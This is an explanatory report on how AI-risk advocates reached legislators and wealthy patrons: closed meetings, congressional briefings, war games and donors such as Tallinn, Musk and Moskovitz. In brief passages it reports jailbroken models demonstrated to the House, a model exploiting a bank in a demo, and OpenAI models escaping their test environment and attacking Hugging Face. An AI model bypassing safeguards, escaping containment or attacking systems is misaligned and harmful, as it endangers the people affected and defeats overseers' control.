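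In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought AI researchers, company founders, economists and philosophers to a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute kept the media out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. Many AI researchers at the time thought talk of dangerous superintelligence embarrassed their field, so a private meeting let them discuss it without appearing to endorse it.

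An open letter followed the same month, calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed, including many leading researchers. The letter didn't mention extinction or commit its signers to building AI more slowly. Within days Elon Musk promised $10 million for such research. He had already publicly called AI a threat to human existence in 2014, so the conference didn't persuade him of the risk, though it probably gave him something respectable to fund.

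Contact between rivals did not make them less competitive. DeepMind's founders and Musk both attended the conference. By the end of the year, Musk had helped start OpenAI, partly because he didn't trust Google, DeepMind's owner, to develop AI alone.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, became interested in AI by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, he recalled that about three years earlier, at a conference on transatlantic affairs, he was about to skip a session on AI because it lay outside his usual concerns. He stayed when the speaker began to describe a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of the board game Go. According to *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, one of his co-authors had urged him not to miss the session.

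Kissinger later consulted technical experts and wrote the essay and two books on AI, one published posthumously. In October 2023 he and the political scientist Graham Allison called for the United States and China to begin talks on controlling AI. The following month, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI, though no public evidence shows that Kissinger's advice was the reason.

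By his own account he had no plan to learn about AI, so his interest is easier to attribute to the conference than that of people who attend a meeting because they are already curious. An event about AI alone would probably never have attracted him. But the story relies on his memory, and it became known because he was famous and wrote about it. Other guests may have heard the same talk and soon forgotten it.

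In Britain, a private meeting came shortly before a change in government policy. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to the government, they discussed risks including existential threats. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. At the summit in Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the same time.

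The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had promised £100 million in April, a month before the three executives arrived. Hinton had left Google at the start of May, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk six days after the Downing Street meeting. The meeting was therefore one of several influences within about six weeks. The summit is the outcome it could most plausibly have affected, since Sunak needed to know that the leading companies would come.

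Sunak could call a summit and create an institute without persuading Parliament. Neither step required anything of the AI companies. Parliament would have had to pass a law to bind them, and it still had not done so three years later.

### What came of the Senate's AI Insight Forums?

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the US Senate, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. The first brought together Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives with labour and civil rights leaders. Schumer told reporters that when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. This didn't show agreement on any particular policy, because people who wanted a licensing system and people who wanted a subsidy could both have raised a hand.

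Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, gave senators a blunt warning at a December forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpassed people at most cognitive tasks. He wrote that nobody understood how to make such systems pursue what people want, and that if they were built before somebody worked this out, the most likely result was human extinction.

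He also told senators what to do:

- Require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the US AI Safety Institute, which should be able to stop a project in an emergency.
- Create an office that could license the most advanced AI development.
- Keep a register of advanced AI chips, recording where they are and who owns them.
- Build an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

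The think tank ITIF presented the opposing view at the same forum. Its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) complained that critics who accuse developers of "playing God" use religious language to polarise the debate, and told policymakers to beware of such grandiose terms. Both organisations published their statements, but the Senate released no full account of the discussion that would show whether any senator questioned Bourgon or took up his proposals.

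In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a report that drew on the forums. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. Hickok and Rotenberg say it contained little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed, despite support from both parties. Congress did not enact a licensing system or Bourgon's mandatory tests.

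Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy contributed to these failures, because the press and public never learned enough about the proposals to push for them. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The two explanations are compatible. But the argument about secrecy is weakened by the Senate's public hearings on AI in 2023, which produced no such law either, even though Altman asked for regulation at one in May. Hickok and Rotenberg had also written to Schumer in June 2023 to object to closed meetings, so they aren't neutral judges of how the meetings turned out.

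Senators seem to have quickly forgotten the forums. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Congress paid AI little attention after them, and that many of the advances senators had heard about were obsolete by 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders complained in April 2026 that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of extinction risk. Sanders was a senator when Schumer held a forum on that subject.

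### Demonstrations for the House in 2026

Members of Congress attended many more private meetings about AI in 2026, along with some public ones.

| Date | Meeting | Audience | Open to the public or press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | House Oversight subcommittee roundtable | Subcommittee members | Press reported the exchanges |
| 22 April | Demonstration of AI models with safeguards removed | All House members invited | No |
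| 23 April | Separate briefings by OpenAI and Anthropic | Homeland Security Committee staff | No, classified |
| 29 April | Sanders's panel of American and Chinese researchers | Anyone | Livestreamed |
| May | Anthropic's demonstration of its Mythos model | Homeland Security Committee | No |
| 16 September | Sanders's briefing with Hinton and others | All senators invited, and some House members came | No |

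The demonstration on 22 April used jailbroken models, which are models manipulated to bypass their built-in safeguards. According to a Politico report reproduced by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the committee hosted it with a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security. Members could use the models themselves.

Members of a House committee were shaken by a meeting with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* quotes August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, who called what he had seen "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, found it frightening how easily the wrong person could get hold of such tools, and said Congress was "light years behind".

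A demonstration avoids a problem that weakened the lobbyists in the experiments, because the audience doesn't have to take an advocate's word for what a system can do. But it persuades people only about the danger it shows. The members saw AI helping a person plan violence, and Pfluger concluded that government and industry should keep children safe. A legislator could support strict rules against that kind of misuse without considering whether people might lose control of an AI system.

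The next day OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on new models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit security flaws. The briefings also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several congressional committees and the White House in the same week. ControlAI's small American team had far less access.

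In May Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to the committee. According to Garbarino, the company told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and it did. The model could also repair the weakness. He concluded that Congress had to act soon and that the government needed access to models like Mythos to defend itself. He wanted testing, guardrails, and a federal law that would override state rules on AI, but he said, "I don't think we should slow down."

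The demonstration evidently created urgency, and Garbarino wanted to use it to get AI into government faster. That is a reasonable response to the threat he saw, since a model that repairs flaws helps defenders. It also suits a company that builds such models, although Anthropic was holding this one back from general sale. For a campaigner who wants superintelligence banned, frightening a committee chairman who opposes slowing down is at best a partial success.

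The May demonstration has the clearest link to formal action. CyberScoop reported at the time that Ogles, the chairman of the cyber security subcommittee, planned a hearing on the topic. He held it on 4 June, with witnesses from Google, an industry body, a security start-up and a digital rights group. He opened by referring to months of roundtables, hearings and briefings with the leading AI companies, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. He might well have held the hearing without the demonstration, because Mythos had been in the news since April.

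Two days before the hearing, President Trump signed an executive order for classified tests of AI systems' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most advanced models. In 2023, Bourgon had asked for compulsory tests. Public information doesn't show whether any private meeting influenced the order.

On 3 August, after four months of briefings, Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez wrote to Altman to request another briefing. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) makes clear that they wrote because OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment. The April demonstration may have made Ogles quicker to react, but that is a guess.

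### Sanders's briefing for senators

*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 September that Sanders had invited every senator to a private, one-hour meeting the following week. His letter cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The planned speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that no AI company was due to speak. By contrast, many chief executives had attended Schumer's first forum.

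Sanders invited both parties, but almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), a South Korean broadcaster's report based largely on NBC News. The invitation probably deterred many of the people Sanders most needed to persuade, because he is one of the most left-wing senators, had already proposed a pause in AI development, and referred to the "extraordinary dangers" of AI in the invitation itself.

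As HuffPost Greece's *Ο «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out, a briefing has no transcript or sworn testimony, so what is known comes from participants who talked to reporters that evening. Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said that only minutes remained to gain meaningful control over AI agents. The public heard the speakers' message at once, but not any doubts that senators raised in the room.

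Three days later Tegmark, who had been one of the speakers, told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The article calls the Senate briefing bipartisan, but it included only one Republican.

Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence at a public conference in Washington on 15 September, the day before the briefing, according to The National's *'Clear safety rules' needed amid rapid AI advances, says Bernie Sanders* (2026). So the briefing didn't cause the bill, though he introduced it a week after the briefing.

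Other senators had also started earlier. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Talks were also under way in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). In the House, Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had responded to the Hugging Face attack with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off dangerous systems (*‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, Mint).

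Kennedy is the most interesting case because his position clearly changed. NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI* reported that he was hesitant to regulate AI but open-minded after one of Schumer's closed sessions. By September 2026 he was saying that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species should be taken seriously. He also tried to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it.

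It isn't clear whether Kennedy made that attempt before or after hearing Hinton. Three years of progress in AI and the attack on Hugging Face are at least as likely to have influenced him as any meeting. He may have accepted Sanders's invitation because he was already worried, in which case the briefing only confirmed his view.

The parties were still divided at the end of the year. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 2 December House Democrats said they wanted to investigate AI companies and impose new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. But the nearly all-Democratic audience in September could prove more useful than it looked, because Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027. Any effect on how they use that majority would not have appeared yet.

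### Boot camps and war games

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs a longer kind of meeting for congressional staff. At its first boot camp on AI, in August 2022, 25 staffers from both parties and both chambers spent three days on campus. The topics in Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) include jobs, data, health care, schools, competition with China, and the large general-purpose models that led to ChatGPT three months later. A three-day course gives staff time to return to a question after they have thought about it, and to meet colleagues from other offices whose help they may later need on a bill.

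Stanford HAI's congressional course is not designed to persuade anyone about extinction risk. Its *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 numbered sessions, including one on reducing risk by making AI safe and robust, one on governance and one on AI agents. None of the titles mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. The speakers at one of the dinners, on "a New Age of U.S.-led Innovation", included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to build advanced AI. Staffers could leave much better informed about AI and more inclined to speed up its development.

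Stanford's account of the first boot camp describes what the speakers taught but includes no test of what the staffers learned or how their views changed. No study appears to have checked whether the participants' offices wrote different bills afterward.

Policy war games try to teach through experience. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that researchers developed for policymakers and others, teams play governments and AI companies. Each round, they decide what to build, how much to spend on safety and whether to cooperate, and a facilitator works out the consequences. A player who has always favoured racing ahead may find that every other team races too and that nobody has time to check whether the technology is safe.

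*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. The facilitators, who had helped design the game, saw races repeatedly destabilise the simulated world, and saw teams reach international agreements and then struggle to keep them. These observations don't show whether participants changed their minds. The designers' assumptions about how AI develops also influence which strategies succeed, so players will learn that racing is dangerous if the rules make it so.

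War games and boot camps would be much easier to evaluate than a private briefing for senators. The organisers know who is coming and have their attention for hours or days, so they could question participants beforehand and again months later. When more staffers apply than there are places, a lottery among qualified applicants would also provide a comparison group at almost no cost.

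## Why were wealthy patrons approached, and what did they do?

For years a handful of rich people paid for most of the work on AI risk, including some of the meetings. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, funded the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, according to the Cambridge research centre on existential risk that he co-founded (CSER, 2015). After that conference, Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the first academic grant programme in AI safety. But some of these people also helped start or finance the companies that now build the most advanced AI.

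### The reasons for asking rich people

Public bodies were unlikely to help while the subject still sounded strange. In an on-stage interview, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn said that unemployment was still the weirdest effect of AI that people could raise in respectable company, and that politicians were especially careful about what they said. Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2018 that his own efforts to warn government had been futile. He said he had met President Obama solely to talk about AI, and had also warned Congress and the state governors.

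Private donors can support ideas that most people doubt and that will probably fail, in the hope that an occasional success makes up for the failures. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, contrasting philanthropists with companies, which have to make a profit, and governments, which have to justify their spending to a wide public. He made the risks of advanced AI a priority that year, partly because so few other donors were funding work on them.

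Small sums also made a large difference. In July 2015, an institute in Oxford and another in Cambridge shared a £1 million grant. The money would enable Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, directed by Nick Bostrom, to become the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). In cancer research, about half a million pounds would make little difference. The university closed the institute in 2024.

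Some patrons had influence as well as money. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Patrons can also reach officials. *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* mentions that Tallinn served on the European Commission's expert group on AI and on an advisory board to Estonia's president.

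The last reason to approach more patrons was to avoid depending on a single one. Tallinn said in 2018 that he couldn't easily give more to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers, because his share of its income would become too large. He wanted other donors to join him. A group with a single patron can lose all its funding if that person dies, loses interest or goes bankrupt, and it may hesitate to criticise them.

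### Jaan Tallinn read a blog

Tallinn became a patron because of posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky that he came across around 2009 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The argument that convinced Tallinn was about recursive self-improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good first set it out in 1965. An AI that can improve its own design becomes better at designing AI, so it can make the next improvement faster, and people might lose the ability to switch it off before they understood what was happening. Tallinn checked the argument for errors as he would check a program for bugs, and when he couldn't find any, he gave the conclusion some probability. He says this habit made him care less about the credentials of the people he listened to.

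Tallinn then used his reputation to support the argument. Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, had heard the case for existential risk many times without taking it seriously. According to Tallinn, Price wrote in the New York Times that he changed his mind because someone with a practical record in software believed it. Price and Tallinn later founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees. Tallinn's name added no evidence about AI, so this is the same kind of persuasion as giving a legislator a list of famous signatories.

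He gave groups a little money at first, and more if they stayed and did useful work. By 2018 he had supported between 10 and 20 groups. He was increasing his giving by then, partly because he doubted that money would mean anything after human-level AI. He was also trying a new message that presented AI as an environmental risk, since people die if the temperature changes much but a machine may not need a stable temperature. He thought China would find the environment easier to discuss than human rights. It is unknown whether the message persuaded anyone.

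Tallinn is the clearest case of persuasion among these patrons, because he has named the writer and the argument that persuaded him, and he changed what he did with his money. But nobody targeted him. Yudkowsky published the argument where a curious programmer could find it, and presumably many other rich people never saw it or weren't impressed.

### Peter Thiel's chessboard

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, supported Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, early on. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists his foundation among the donors that have given at least $500,000. Thiel also funded the yearly AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted, and Demis Hassabis met him there, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people.

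Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted money to build artificial general intelligence. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel in 2010, and that Hassabis had spent a year preparing to win Thiel over through chess. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, gives a slightly different account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, in which Hassabis talked about bishops and knights at the conference, was invited to Thiel's house, and made his pitch there the next day.

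Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investors. Mallaby says they got half the company in return and that Hassabis had no other willing investor. So an institute worried about superintelligence had introduced the first major company trying to build it to the man whose money made that company possible. DeepMind's founders saw no conflict, because they believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to do the work.

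By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing because he thought AI was too expensive and had become too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, his fund still held over a quarter of the shares, more than Hassabis did. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* put the stake at about $164 million, assuming a sale price of $600 million.

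Thiel's support for the safety cause did not last. *EA as Antichrist* quotes him saying that the Antichrist would probably look like a great humanitarian and an effective altruist. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money, and many of them worry about AI. The paper summarises his view as a fear of stagnation, with AI as the only promising way out. If a campaigner wins a patron by describing how powerful AI could become, the patron may years later remember only that power.

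### Elon Musk, the worried investor

About two years after the Thiel deal, Hassabis had lunch with Musk at SpaceX. Musk said people should settle Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow them there. Metz and colleagues say Musk had never considered this and was speechless, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Hassabis was warning Musk, but he was also pitching his company to a possible investor.

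Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By then he had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, so the book can only have strengthened a fear he already had.

Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 is easier to connect with outreach. He was already an adviser to CSER. In the announcement, reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he explained that leading AI researchers were saying that safety mattered, and he agreed with them. Those researchers had just signed the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference. The money went to 37 research projects, including $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.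 Open Philanthropy contributed additional funding.

Four months after the gift, on 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he suggested, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI email archives* includes the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. In June Altman proposed a non-profit governed by five people: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

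Altman's email came before two events that feature in accounts of OpenAI's origin, so neither can have given him the idea, though they may have made Musk keener. The usual story begins with a quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, when Larry Page, then head of Google, called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. The second event was on 14 August, when Musk hosted the first meeting of a board meant to oversee DeepMind's ethics under Google. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis believed that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, used what they heard there to set up a rival. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, and if he is right, it could have influenced Musk's answer to Altman from the start.

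In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million over its first few years, but he wrote to Altman that he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be going in the wrong direction (Tech Emails has the message).

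In late 2017 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and attach it to his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI then needed money quickly. It formed a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and Microsoft's total investment had reached $13 billion by 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Dario Amodei and others thought the Microsoft deal made OpenAI too commercial. They tried and failed to get Altman removed, then left to start Anthropic. Musk founded his own AI company in 2023, so a project meant to be a safer alternative to Google had led to three more competitors.

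Musk sued, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gift. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to decide that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the trial left open whether a donor can hold an AI laboratory to its original mission. By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

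### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna hired advisers first

The largest patrons of AI safety, Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, were philanthropists before they took up AI. In 2010 Tuna left her job as a journalist to work out how they should give away most of the fortune Moskovitz had made at Facebook. She wanted to know how to do the most good, but was often told to follow her passions instead, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025). The following year the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

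Karnofsky was the person who had to be convinced about AI. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, explaining that he would not recommend it to donors because he doubted both its arguments about AI and its competence. Because the criticism was public and specific, his opponents could answer it. In 2016, after several more years of reading and talking to people in the field, he announced that he had changed his mind about the importance of the risk.

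Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion across all their causes, and their foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They rely on Coefficient Giving for research and recommendations. Convincing one sceptical adviser was therefore worth far more to a campaigner than convincing most millionaires. It took about four years. It is hard to say who deserves the credit, because by 2016 Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico letter had made the subject respectable and AI had improved a lot.

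### Two fortunes from cryptocurrency

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. Most of the gift was in Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent Buterin an enormous quantity without asking him, and nobody could have sold that much of it at the quoted price. He already knew the subject, having given MIRI about $764,000 in 2017.

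Buterin attached no conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says he is its largest donor by far and has no part in its decisions. The institute keeps some of the money as an endowment. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, and did only limited fundraising. It refuses donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's. An organisation that depended on yearly appeals would find it much harder to refuse such donations, and would have less freedom to campaign for a ban on superintelligence.

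The movement helped Sam Bankman-Fried become a patron. When he was still a student, the philosopher William MacAskill had suggested to him that a talented person could often do more good by getting rich and donating than by working for a charity, an argument MacAskill also made in a 2013 paper. Bankman-Fried went into finance and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic preparedness and other causes. He also led an investment round in Anthropic, to which his companies contributed $500 million.

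FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, so people who had left other jobs because they were promised grants lost their income. The bankruptcy lawyers also sought to recover money that had already been paid out, and examined $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX's stake in Anthropic eventually sold for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors.

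Four years earlier, Tallinn had described the danger of depending on one donor, but he was thinking of the donor's share of a charity's funding, not of fraud. Charities can limit their dependence by taking money from several people. They can do less about fraud, because few of them can audit a billionaire, and people are less inclined to question a donor with a reputation for generosity.

### Did the warnings start a race?

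Altman himself wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky thinks companies like OpenAI will get everyone killed, but DeepMind's funding records support the claim that he helped it raise money.

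A warning about AI can prompt a listener to start a company to build it. Someone who accepts that AI will become immensely powerful, and also thinks that nobody can stop it, will want it to be in good hands, and most people trust their own. Altman went through these steps in about three sentences of an email to Musk. Metz and colleagues find it paradoxical that the people who say they fear AI most have often been especially keen to create it. Mallaby says every early laboratory began with somebody insisting that they mustn't destroy humanity.

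One commenter on the OpenAI emails concludes that the very clever and very rich people involved made things much worse than if they had refused to take part. Another thinks Page's views hardly mattered, because people like Musk want to do the most important thing there is, and Musk would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead.

Companies might well have raced to develop AI anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed how well a neural network could recognise objects, and Google, Microsoft and Baidu soon bid the price of their three-person company up to $44 million. Philosophers didn't have to persuade these companies that AI was valuable. Mallaby is inclined to think the race was inevitable. His reviewer on LessWrong is unconvinced, pointing out that hostile countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons.

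Both views can be partly right. Large companies would surely have built powerful AI eventually. But DeepMind had one willing investor in 2010, and OpenAI would probably not have existed without Musk, who was acting out of fear of AI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 then ended the caution other companies had shown about launching such products. The outreach therefore probably added competitors to the race and brought it forward, though nobody can say by how many years.

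Rich people can also be persuaded of AI's power without hearing about its risks. In 2022 Bill Gates told Altman he doubted that language models would amount to much until one could pass an advanced school biology exam. Five months later OpenAI's staff brought GPT-4 to his house, and it got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. Microsoft was adding the technology to its products within weeks. The demonstration was meant to sell the technology, and it was much more effective than anything campaigners have shown to Congress.

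### Did the investors gain influence?

Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, saw no contradiction in building a technology he worried about. He said the benefits would be huge and the aim was to reduce the harm, not to stop development. Investors and donors can similarly argue that someone was going to fund the technology anyway, and that it is better if the funder cares about safety and has a say in decisions.

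The seats have achieved little so far. In 2014 DeepMind's founders made Google accept a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any general AI. Musk lost his say when Google bought out the shareholders. Google's published principles included a promise not to build AI for weapons until the company removed it in February 2025. Hassabis no longer has much faith in such arrangements. *WilliamKiely's Shortform* quotes him from Mallaby's book as saying that even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch".

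A seat on OpenAI's board was the strongest form of influence for a donor, because the board could dismiss the chief executive. Open Philanthropy's $30 million had secured a seat for Karnofsky, and when he left in 2021, Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him. Employees threatened to follow him and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The board's formal power to stop the company proved ineffective once staff and investors had more money at stake than donors did.

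Tallinn's shares gave him even less control. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, though he served as a director for the investors. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*. He used any influence he had in either company privately, so outsiders can't judge it.

Campaigners did gain a real benefit, though it is small compared with the harm of a faster race. They still rely on the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and its most useful signatures are those of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Those three were willing to sign partly because they came from circles where people took the danger seriously. If the leading companies had grown out of advertising or defence firms with no such history, a legislator might never have heard a chief executive say that his own product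 could kill everyone.

### What can six patrons show?

These patrons are well known because they said yes. Nobody kept a list of the rich people who turned advocates down, so the advocates' success rate with patrons is unknown. Most of the six made their money in software or on the internet and already enjoyed arguments about the future. A method that worked on them might not work on someone who inherited a property company.

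None of these patrons was won over by a formal presentation from an organisation asking for money. Tallinn read a blog, Musk was provoked by a remark over lunch, and Moskovitz and Tuna trusted an adviser who had taken years to change his own mind. Musk's 2015 gift comes closest to an ordinary fundraising success, but he had already been worried for about two years when he made it.

Donations vary so much in size that an average would be meaningless. One patron who agrees can give more than a thousand smaller donors combined, so it makes sense to keep asking even if nearly everyone refuses. For the same reason, one bad choice of patron, such as Bankman-Fried, can do a great deal of damage.

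Surveys offer little evidence of how many other rich people might be receptive. The best-known one comes from a meeting of chief executives that Yale University held in June 2023, about two weeks after the statement on extinction risk. Of the 119 who answered, 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and another 8% within five. The remaining 58% said it could never happen and they weren't worried. Respondents were asked what AI could do, not how likely it was to do it, and they had chosen to attend the meeting. No comparable survey of the very rich seems to have been published, and much has happened in AI since this one.

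### Donor advisers and new money in 2026

The funding is now much larger and somewhat less concentrated. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives rough figures for each of the main funders. Many of the figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
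|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 total in this table and would supply a little under three-fifths in 2026, so funding would still depend heavily on one couple. Some groups have reduced this risk by raising money from several funders. The research organisation FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

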